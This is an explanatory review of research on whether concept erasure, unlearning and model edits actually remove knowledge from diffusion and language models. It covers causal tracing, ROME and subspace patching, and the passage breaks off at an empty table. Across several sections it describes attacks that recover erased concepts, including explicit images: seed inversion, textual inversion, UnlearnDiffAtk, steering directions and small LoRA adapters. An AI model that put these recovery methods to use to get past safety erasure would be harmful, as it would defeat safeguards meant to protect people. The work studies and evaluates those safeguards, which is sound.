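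### A seed for every image

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, ran erased models backward. They took an image of the erased concept and looked for a seed from which the erased model would rebuild it, a procedure called diffusion inversion. A denoising step turns a noisy image z_t into a slightly cleaner one, z_(t−1). Solving that step for the noisier image gives

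z_t = a_t · z_(t−1) + b_t · ε(z_t, t, caption)

where a_t and b_t are known constants and ε is the denoiser's noise prediction. The unknown z_t is on both sides, so the simplest method puts z_(t−1) into the denoiser instead, since neighboring steps differ little. More accurate methods, including the one used here, then refine the estimate several times before moving on. After 50 steps, the procedure arrives at a seed.

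The seed has as many numbers as the compressed image, so it can encode any image. Suppose a denoiser always predicted zero noise. Each backward step would only scale the image's values down a little, and the seed would be a faint copy of the church. Running the model forward would scale the values back up and restore the church perfectly, even though the denoiser contains no information about churches.

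Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore require the seed to be likely as well as effective. They measure the quality of the rebuilt image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log10(255² / mean squared pixel error)

They treat 25 decibels as high quality, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They measure the seed's likelihood by its negative log-likelihood under the normal distribution:

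NLL(z) = (k/2) · ln(2π) + ½ · Σ zᵢ², with k = 16,384

Random seeds have a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A good seed has an NLL close to that value, rather than as low as possible. The all-zeros seed has the lowest NLL, about 15,000, but gives poor images because training did not include such seeds.

Inversion gives somewhat unusual seeds even for ordinary pictures, so the researchers also inverted reference images without the concept, taken from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They then calculated

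relative distance = D(concept seeds, random seeds) / D(reference seeds, random seeds)

where D, the earth mover's distance, measures how much work it takes to reshape one set of NLL values into the other. If erasure works, the relative distance should be high, because the model should need unusual seeds to draw the concept. A value near 1 means that the concept's seeds are about as typical as those of ordinary photographs.

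They tested nine erasure methods. The relative distances for five of their six concepts, including the tench, a freshwater fish, were:

| Model | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never erased | 2.06 | 2.17 | 0.52 | 1.98 | 1.76 |
| ESD | 2.00 | 2.43 | 0.42 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| FMN | 1.96 | 2.12 | 0.53 | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| SPM | 2.01 | 2.17 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 1.37 |
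| AdvUnlearn | 2.02 | 2.15 | 0.52 | 1.98 | 1.33 |
| SalUn | 1.78 | 1.77 | 0.49 | 1.71 | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 1.89 | 2.04 | 0.47 | 1.71 | not tested |
| Scissorhands | 2.17 | 2.22 | 1.03 | 1.05 | not tested |
| UCE | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.51 |
| AC | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.70 |

Image quality varied even less. On images of tench, every model scored 31.41 decibels, whether or not the concept had been erased. On images of churches, the scores ranged from 28.71 to 28.76 decibels, and a classifier recognized a church in 96% of the images each model rebuilt. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased concepts persist in the models.

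We would expect identical scores if erasure had left the concepts intact, but also if the test didn't depend on whether a model retained the concept. The PSNR is probably nearly constant because all the models share a decoder, which limits how well any of them can reproduce an image.

### What a likely seed shows

The relative distance is hard to interpret without the scores for the original model, which had no concepts erased. Rusanovsky and colleagues write that a value below 1 suggests something is wrong with the model, yet the original model scores 0.52 on tench. This may be partly because Stable Diffusion apparently generated the concept images itself, while the reference images are real photographs.

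The ratio can also fall because erasure disturbed the reference images. SalUn moved the seeds for churches 37% further from random seeds than in the original model, as a good erasure should. But it moved the seeds for the reference images, which are ordinary photographs, 58% further. The ratio therefore fell from 2.06 to 1.78, which makes SalUn seem to have made churches easier to draw.

A deeper problem is that the NLL depends only on the seed's length. Random seeds have a length close to 128, the square root of 16,384, and any vector rescaled to that length passes the test. A seed that still contained the outline of a church could therefore have the same NLL as random noise.

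Finding a seed that produces a church is little evidence of how often the model draws churches, even if that seed is typical in every respect. The probability depends on how many seeds produce a church, which inversion doesn't measure. An erased model might draw a church from only one seed in a billion, and that seed could look ordinary.

One experiment comes close to a random-target control. The researchers shuffled small patches of a church picture and inverted the result in a model with churches erased. The seed's NLL was 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average for random seeds, and the PSNR was 15 decibels. The intact picture gave an NLL of 23,050 and a PSNR of about 26 decibels. So the test can fail, at least on one image unlike anything in the training data. But a model never trained on churches would still have been trained on walls, windows and towers, and it might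 reconstruct a church far better than a jumble of patches.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also found ten distinct seeds for each of five images per concept, by starting the search from unrelated photographs. They suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable because so many seeds are available. The original model also has many seeds for each image, and a flexible search should find them. Kuratov and colleagues similarly found widely scattered vectors for the same text.

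### The same search on an untrained network

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the untrained-model control. They used a denoiser with random weights and an empty prompt to invert 50 images in Van Gogh's style. A classifier recognized the style in 48% of the rebuilt images, and in 60% when they used gradient descent to make each backward step more accurate. For portraits of a celebrity, the corresponding rates were 86% and 88%.

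The random network seems to behave much like the useless denoiser described above. The squared length of the noisy image should change from step to step in a predictable way:

expected squared length at step t = ᾱ_t · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · 16,384

Here z₀ is the compressed image and ᾱ_t is the share of the image that remains at step t, which falls from 1 to almost 0. The length roughly followed this rule in a trained model but collapsed in the random network. Xiang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that applied whenever the squared length fell more than ten standard deviations below its expected value. With the penalty, the classifier no longer recognized any of the random network's images.

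At the last step, this check measures the same thing as the NLL, because both depend only on the seed's length. The measure used by Rusanovsky and colleagues would therefore probably have flagged the random network too, which is a good reason to use it.

Trained models that had erased a concept still passed the stricter test. Across eight erasure methods, the classifiers recognized the concept in 89.5% of the rebuilt images of churches, 75% of those of tench and 66.8% of those in Van Gogh's style. Against STEREO, a method designed to withstand attacks, the search recovered Van Gogh's style 46% of the time, while none of the five text-based attacks recovered it. Xiang and colleagues see this as strong evidence that erasure cuts the link between words and images but leaves the visual knowledge in place. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) also identifies inversion as the most severe weakness of models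 with erased concepts.

However, a random network is a weak control, because it can't remove noise from any picture. A model trained on millions of other pictures but no churches would be a much stronger one. People use inversion to edit their own photographs, which weren't in the model's training data, so a model can rebuild a particular image without having been trained on it. It's still unclear whether a model can rebuild a church without having been trained on any churches.

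Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues trained an image generator from scratch on about nine million photographs after filtering out art (*Opt-In Art*, 2024). They checked 10,000 of the remaining images and found no paintings, although 71 contained other artwork, such as sculptures. Inverting Van Gogh's paintings in this model would show how well a competent denoiser can rebuild a style that was not in its training data.

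### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Inversion gives almost every erased model the same score, so it doesn't distinguish deeper erasures from shallower ones. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) considers two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw a church, but the word "church" no longer makes it do so. In destruction-based removal, the word still steers the model toward churches, but the model now assigns them low probability and draws something similar instead. Finding another way to reach the concept should recover it after avoidance but not after destruction.

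They applied several tests to seven methods, using ten objects and three art styles:

- Textual inversion uses 100 images of the concept to learn a new input vector for the prompt.
- UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompt tokens that bring the concept back.
- In diffusion completion, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the erased model finishes the image.
- In inpainting, the erased model fills in the missing center of a picture.
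- The noise probe adds extra random noise after every step and keeps the best of 24 images, as judged by CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the concept. The last column covers concepts that nobody had tried to erase.

| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 10 steps | Noise probe | Unrelated concepts |
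|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The ranking of erasure methods depends on the test. RECE resists UnlearnDiffAtk better than ESD-u does but is much weaker than ESD-u against textual inversion. STEREO looks the most thorough under a plain prompt, UnlearnDiffAtk and the noise probe, yet it draws the concept in 21.2% of cases when the original model has begun the image, and in 3.2% when the original model has run only the first five steps.

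Lu and colleagues place UCE and both versions of ESD near avoidance, and gradient ascent near destruction. They found further support in the images each model generated as erasure progressed. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent substitute for the concept, while the ESD models produced a variety of things. They stress that the division isn't absolute, since Task Vector resists optimized prompts but still generates a recognizable *Starry Night* when part of the picture is missing.

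The tests also differ in how much information about the concept they give the model. Textual inversion is a standard way to teach an image generator something new, such as the look of a user's dog, so a vector learned from 100 images may itself carry part of the concept. In diffusion completion, the original model has already laid out the image before the erased model completes it. Inpainting leaves more than 80% of the picture visible. The classifier scores the whole picture, including the visible part, and its scores were between 62% and 69% for every erased model.

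The noise probe supplies the least information about the concept. It uses no images of the concept, and choosing one image out of 24 conveys at most log2(24) ≈ 4.6 bits, far too little to describe a church. The rise from 1.0% to 27.7% for ESD-u is therefore the best evidence in the table that a concept survived. A standard sampler that adds ordinary random noise already reached 13%, so much of the rise doesn't require the probe's extra noise. Keeping the best of 24 images may account for some of the rest.

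Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero. They assume that traces of the concept remain, which is the point in dispute. Without that assumption, a nonzero probability would be little evidence that the concept survived, because random noise at every step can in principle produce almost any image, even in a model never trained on the concept.

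The erasure methods that best resist recovery also do the most damage to other concepts. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the classifier recognized only about 52% of unrelated concepts, compared with 75% after UCE. But general damage can't fully explain the resistance, because a model that still draws other concepts half the time and the erased one only 0.6% of the time has lost something specific to that concept.

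### One direction for every prompt

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues tested a single intervention across scenes. They compared the original model's activations on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with, for example, a cat in one and a dog in the other. From a few dozen features of the difference, they built a direction for "cat" and added it to the erased model's activations throughout generation. They then tested the same direction on new scenes, with a control that gave the same values to randomly chosen features.

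In models erased with ESD-x, the direction restored bicycles in 100% of images, cats in 74% and Van Gogh's style in 12%. With ESD-u, the figures were 100%, 10% and 0%. The random features restored none of these. The results come from whichever of two settings did better on the test, so the low figures for Van Gogh are, if anything, too high. The method can restore some styles, since it restored Georges Seurat's in 94% of images with ESD-x.

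By contrast, when Rusanovsky and colleagues searched for a seed for each image, the classifier recognized Van Gogh's style in 88% of the images from every model. Shi and colleagues caution that their direction comes from the original model and carries information about the concept, so the erased model may be assembling a bicycle from that information. Their failures apply only to the directions and strengths they tried.

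### Six images and a small adapter

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, retrain the erased model slightly instead. They invert six images of the concept in the erased model, stopping at step 35 of 50, and blend the resulting noisy images to make more. The erased model then turns these into 33 training pictures. The researchers train a small LoRA adapter on them for 500 steps, which takes about 15 minutes, and ask the model to draw the concept from 50 new prompts. They define

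recovery score = (after − before) / (original − before)

where each term is the share of images in which a classifier finds the concept. With ESD, parachutes went from 6% to 82%, and the original model scored 100%, so the recovery score is 76/94, or 81%.

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In short-term forgetting, the visual features remain and only the link from the prompt is broken, so the concept returns easily. In long-term forgetting, the concept has been replaced by something else, and the model has to relearn it. They first sorted the methods by how well explicit images returned, with FMN, SPM and ESD as short-term and SalUn, EraseDiff, AdvUnlearn and Scissorhands among the long-term methods. But on parachutes, the model erased with SalUn recovered from 8% to 86%, slightly better than with ESD, so they apply each label to a combination of method and concept.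 The scores measure how far each model recovered after the same amount of training, not how quickly.

This table sets their results for churches beside those of Xiang and colleagues for the same erasure methods:

| Method | Plain prompt | After adapter training | Seed search with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 52% | 88% | 92% |
| SPM | 44% | 86% | 90% |
| ESD | 14% | 76% | 90% |
| SalUn | 10% | 66% | 90% |
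| EraseDiff | 6% | 54% | 94% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 18% | 92% |
| Scissorhands | 0% | 2% | 90% |

All seven models score about equally in the seed search but differ widely after adapter training. Neither result directly measures lost knowledge. AdvUnlearn, for example, retrains the text encoder, so the denoiser should still be able to draw churches as well as before. Polowczyk and colleagues class it as long-term forgetting, in which the original knowledge has been replaced, but it more likely failed to recover because the altered encoder no longer gives the adapter a usable signal for the word "church". Scissorhands may have failed to recover because it had badly damaged the model's images in general.

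The supplied images can't explain the whole recovery, since the same amount of training on images of the same concept gave such different results. They could still explain a good part of it, because a few dozen images can teach a style to a model trained on almost no art. Ren and colleagues started with their model trained on photographs and, for each of 17 painters, including Van Gogh, trained an adapter on 9 to 50 paintings. In a comparison of styles, 76.2% of participants preferred the resulting images to those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated when given the painter's name.

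Training the adapter on six pictures may restore much less. For Van Gogh's style, it raised ESD's score only from 16% to 28% and did not change the scores of three of the six methods. Polowczyk and colleagues say the style is readily relearned, which fits their sample pictures better than these scores, but they warn that the classifier is unreliable for paintings.

One of their results resembles a held-out test. Adapters trained on explicit images of men also brought back explicit images of women, and vice versa. This suggests recall, but the two kinds of image have far more in common with each other than the independent facts Deeb and Roger used.

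A better control would train the same adapter on six pictures of an object that the original model had never learned, such as a newly designed machine with an invented name. If the model then drew the machine from new prompts about as often as the ESD model draws parachutes, six pictures would be enough to teach an object, and the recovery would be no evidence that the ESD model had kept the concept of a parachute. If it rarely did, most of the recovery would have to come from what the ESD model had kept.

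## Edits as evidence of where knowledge is stored

Researchers who want to know where in the network a model stores a fact or a behavior often cite edits as evidence. They change one small part of the model, see that one fact changes while others stay the same, and conclude that this part stored the fact.

A successful edit supports that conclusion only if the edit would probably have failed had the fact been somewhere else. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

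P(edit here succeeds | fact stored here) / P(edit here succeeds | fact stored elsewhere)

If edits succeed almost everywhere, the ratio is close to 1 and a success is hardly any evidence of location.

### Tracing the Eiffel Tower to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method for locating a fact, called causal tracing, and a method for changing it, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". Causal tracing runs the model on this sentence in three ways:

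1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Eiffel Tower". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token position, and let the model continue from there.

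The effect of that activation is

indirect effect = P(Paris | noise, one activation restored) − P(Paris | noise)

Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where the model carries information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward steps recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model has nearly finished computing the answer by then. They inferred that feed-forward steps in the middle layers look up what the model knows about the subject as it reaches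 the end of the name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

### Writing Rome into one layer

ROME tests this account by changing what one feed-forward step produces for the Eiffel Tower. It treats the step's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that takes in a vector k, the key, and returns a vector Wk, the value. To move the tower to Rome, the method proceeds as follows:

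1. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower", and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token. The average is the tower's key, k*.
2. It runs a gradient search for a value, v*, that makes the model complete the sentence with "Rome" when it replaces the step's output at that token. The loss also penalizes changes to the way the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
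3. It replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes how keys vary. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the layer now returns the new value for the tower. For any other key k, the output shifts in the same direction, but the shift is scaled by k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. This factor is close to zero if the two keys have little in common, so the edit can leave the outputs for most other subjects nearly unchanged.

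The edit also changes the model's answers to related prompts. On their project page, Meng and colleagues show GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome in response to prompts about traveling there from Berlin or about nearby sights. They also tested 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL. After editing, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 96.4% of reworded prompts. It still gave the correct answer the higher probability for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on reworded prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

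The second step is a per-example search that is given the answer. Fort's attacks showed that one freely chosen activation vector can force far more than a single word, so forcing "Rome" is easy. The rewordings and the questions about travel are held-out tests, and success on them shows that the rest of the model can combine the new value with what it already stores about Rome. But no model learned in training that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so the edit proves that the layer can hold a fact about the tower's location, but not that it held the original one. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If they are right, a successful edit at one of these layers can't show which of them held "Paris".

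Meng and colleagues' better evidence comes from running ROME at every combination of layer and token position they could. It worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and success on rewordings peaked at layer 18, within the range that tracing had picked out. Edits to attention in the late layers made the model repeat the new statement without applying it to other wordings. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store facts. But they compared averages over many facts, and two averages can peak in the same region for different reasons. If tracing locates individual facts, a fact it places in layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6 than a fact it places in layer 18.

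### Edit success fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they ran ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, expressed as the share of the lost probability that restoration brings back. Following common practice, they restored several neighboring layers at once, in this case five.

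At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still changed them. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

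This result is partly a ceiling effect. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% must reflect ROME's poor performance at the last layer. The ceiling makes these scores a weak test of tracing, but also makes edit success nearly useless as evidence of location. If we treat the scores as success rates, the ratio at the start of this section can't exceed about 1/0.96, or 1.04, outside the last layer.

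Tracing did little better on measures with more room to vary. For scores on reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Looking only at the 74 facts that tracing placed in a few layers did not help either, although those facts should have been the easiest to locate.

Perhaps overwriting is the wrong task, since a researcher can write a new fact without touching the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each closer to causal tracing in some respect. This table applies them to the Eiffel Tower and gives the share of variation in rewrite scores that the choice of layer explained, followed by the percentage points that tracing added:

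| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Rome" more likely | 94.7% + 0.1 | 77.5% + 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer from the corrupted run | 29.4% + 1.5 | 75.1% + 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Paris" less likely | 85.7% + 0.0 | 69.8% + 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Paris" more likely | 88.0% + 0.0 | 42.4% + 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Paris" more likely despite noise on the subject | 42.2% + 0.3 | 63.4% + 3.2 |

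Fact erasure is the most natural test of storage, because removing "Paris" should be easiest at the layer that holds it. For erasure, tracing added almost nothing to predictions of edit success. Tracing and editing agreed best for fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and goal as tracing. Even then, always editing the same early or middle layer would work better than choosing the layer by tracing.

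Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If so, many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. They still consider tracing informative about where a model carries information during a run, which they distinguish from where to intervene. Their experiments also can't establish whether tracing finds where facts are stored, since nobody knows where GPT-J stores these facts.

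### Sixteen attention heads

An edit that covers many inputs can't depend on the answer to any one question, so it might seem like better evidence. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines an edit of this kind that makes a model, Alpaca-7B, answer more truthfully by changing a few of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Alpaca-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. The paper uses TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

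They began with an existing method, inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate. For each of these heads, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average on true ones. It then adds a multiple of this difference to the head's output while the model writes. A language model trained as a judge rates the answers for truthfulness and for informativeness. The main score is the product of the two ratings, so a model can't do well by declining to answer.

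Editing the 16 selected heads raised the score. As a control, Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit to 16 randomly drawn sets of 16 heads. The random sets did much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. A researcher could easily have stopped here and reported that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the edit. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and adding it does little. The control may therefore have compared good edits at the chosen heads with bad edits at the others.

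### The best edit at each place

To compare places fairly, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each one. In each layer, a matrix W turns the combined output o of the 32 heads into an update to the residual stream r. They allowed an edit of the form

r_new = r + ⟨a, o⟩ · Wb

The vector b works like a steering vector for the heads, and it must be zero for every head outside the chosen set. The dot product ⟨a, o⟩ sets the edit's strength, which depends on the input. The edit is equivalent to adding the rank-1 matrix Wbaᵀ to W.

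The researchers trained a and b on pairs of true and false answers to minimize

loss = Σ [log(p(true) / p₀(true)) − log(p(false) / p₀(false)) − m]²

where p is an answer's probability under the edited model, p₀ is its probability under the original and m is a fixed margin. The loss is lowest when the edit shifts the model toward the true answer by that margin. "The best edit at this place" then has a definite meaning: the a and b with the lowest loss, given which entries of b may differ from zero. The form of the edit, the training data and the loss stay the same from place to place. Gradient search may miss the exact minimum, but it gives each set of heads a much fairer chance than the difference of averages does.

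Optimized edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as the same kind of update applied to all the heads, which Wang and Veitch treat as fine-tuning the full model. Optimized edits to many of the random sets worked just as well, although the same sets had failed with the weaker edit, which had made the selected heads look special.

Because 16 heads might give an edit too much freedom, Wang and Veitch also sampled 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit at each. Five of them matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 70. This would also explain why the random sets succeeded, since at a rate of five in 24, a random set of 16 heads would include at least one such head about 98% of the time.

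The single-head edits restrict only b to one head, so the strength ⟨a, o⟩ can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. Such an edit writes through one head's 128 numbers but reads all 4,096. Restricting a in the same way would test whether a single head is enough.

Unlike ROME's edit, each of these edits is shared across questions. Wang and Veitch trained each one on 60% of the questions and kept the rest for validation and testing, so the edits can't have worked by storing the test answers. This supports the view that the model could already answer more truthfully than it did. It doesn't show where the knowledge is stored, because edits at random heads also work on the test questions. Patching a learned subspace of activations, instead of whole heads, raises a similar doubt about location.

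The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for the model's knowledge than for the text it generates, but they don't consider the scores rigorous evidence even for that.

The random-head control is also demanding, because a head that normally has nothing to do with truthfulness may still be able to push the residual stream in a useful direction once a search has found that direction. Equal success at random heads therefore shows that success at the selected heads was no evidence that they play a special part, but it doesn't prove that all heads play the same part in ordinary use. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require showing that the behavior depends on them, and successful edits elsewhere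 make that dependence less likely.

### Edits that last

The best defense of edits as evidence depends on how well they hold up, not just on whether they work at first. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. They argue that methods which measure only effects on the output tend to find the parts of a model that extract a fact and put it into words. Editing those parts may leave the fact itself stored in the model, where another prompt can retrieve it.

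They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then trained Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen layers. As controls, they applied the same training to components chosen by causal tracing, to random components and to the whole model. The random and traced sets had as many weights as the chosen layers, so the comparison already included a form of random-location control with an optimized edit.

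The differences appeared when they changed the test. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing. They also used Deeb and Roger's method, retraining each model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the original knowledge after edits to the lookup layers, and as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. In models edited outside the lookup layers, probes could still read the original sport from early layers, in some cases almost perfectly.

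*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which an edited model returns to its old answer partly because some attention heads in later layers still hold the original knowledge.

This evidence is much better than a successful edit alone, because an edit that overrides a fact should be easier to undo than one that removes it. But editing the lookup layers didn't always work better. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most choices of location did about equally well. The retraining test was also informative on only one of their tasks, because on the others the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all, wherever the edit had been. The probe results after editing are weaker support than the retraining results, because probes helped choose the lookup layers.

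### Facts planted in known weights

All of these studies lack an independent record of where the model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created one by controlling which weights each fact could change. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

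They then applied several unlearning methods to three of the groups and checked whether the methods had changed the right weights. They scored each weight by how much, or in what direction, unlearning changed it, and measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set scores higher than one from outside it. A method whose changes are unrelated to location gets a precision of 0.5.

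For email addresses in the smaller model, the SimNPO method suppressed the facts almost as well as an oracle that was given the weights to change. Yet SimNPO's precision was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. A method could therefore succeed while changing weights almost without regard to the known location of the facts. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, also had low precision and was the least effective at suppressing the facts. It can only edit certain matrices, but counting only the weights in those matrices did not improve its precision.

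The same experiment gives some support to the defense by Guo and colleagues. Boglioni and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on other people's details, then prompted them up to 200 times for each forgotten person. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, and AlphaEdit's leaked many. But SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licenses. In the larger model, another low-precision method leaked no phone numbers.

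Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) were more skeptical in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, finding in controlled experiments that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of weights. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, since changing any of many sets of weights could be enough to suppress a fact, while fewer of those changes would keep it from returning.

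The oracle's advantage could also come partly from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. Applying the same unlearning method to an equal number of weights in the wrong location would test this. If the resulting models leaked as few addresses as the oracle's, resistance to retraining would be no better a guide to where knowledge is stored than the success of the original edit. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such confined places, in which case there would be no single right location to find.

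## Learned subspaces and maps between models and algorithms

Activation patching uses only values the model has produced, whereas edits and optimized vectors can put in values it would never compute itself. A researcher runs the model on a source input and copies an activation from that run into the model's run on a base input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of copying from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activation matters for recalling where a landmark is.

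A whole activation holds much besides the landmark's location, so researchers often copy only part of it. In the simplest version of subspace patching, the part is a single direction v, a vector of length one:

h_patched = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

The patch gives the base activation the source's value along v and changes nothing at right angles to v.

Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent. The researcher proposes an algorithm the model might be using and picks one of the algorithm's variables. DAS then adjusts v over many pairs of inputs until the patched model gives the answer the algorithm would give if that variable had its value from the source input. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the two answers match.

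DAS avoids the main weaknesses of per-example optimization because it learns one direction for the whole dataset, and researchers can test that direction on new pairs. Intervening on the direction can still succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### A three-neuron network

For a patch along a direction v to work, the source and base activations must differ along v, and moving the activation along v must change the output. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of the network.

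Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron is disconnected, because it holds the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero on ordinary inputs, although the output would respond if it changed. The third does the work. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching gives:

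| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two inputs differ along the combined direction only because of the first neuron. The patch spreads that difference evenly over the first and second neurons, raising each by 2. The output ignores the first neuron and doubles the second, so it becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The combined direction therefore looks as good as the third neuron if we judge only by the output.

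### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives milk to someone, and the model correctly fills in "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The feed-forward step in layer 8 contributes very little.

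They used DAS to find one direction for the position signal inside that feed-forward step and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch copied the value along the direction from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. They measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

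| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
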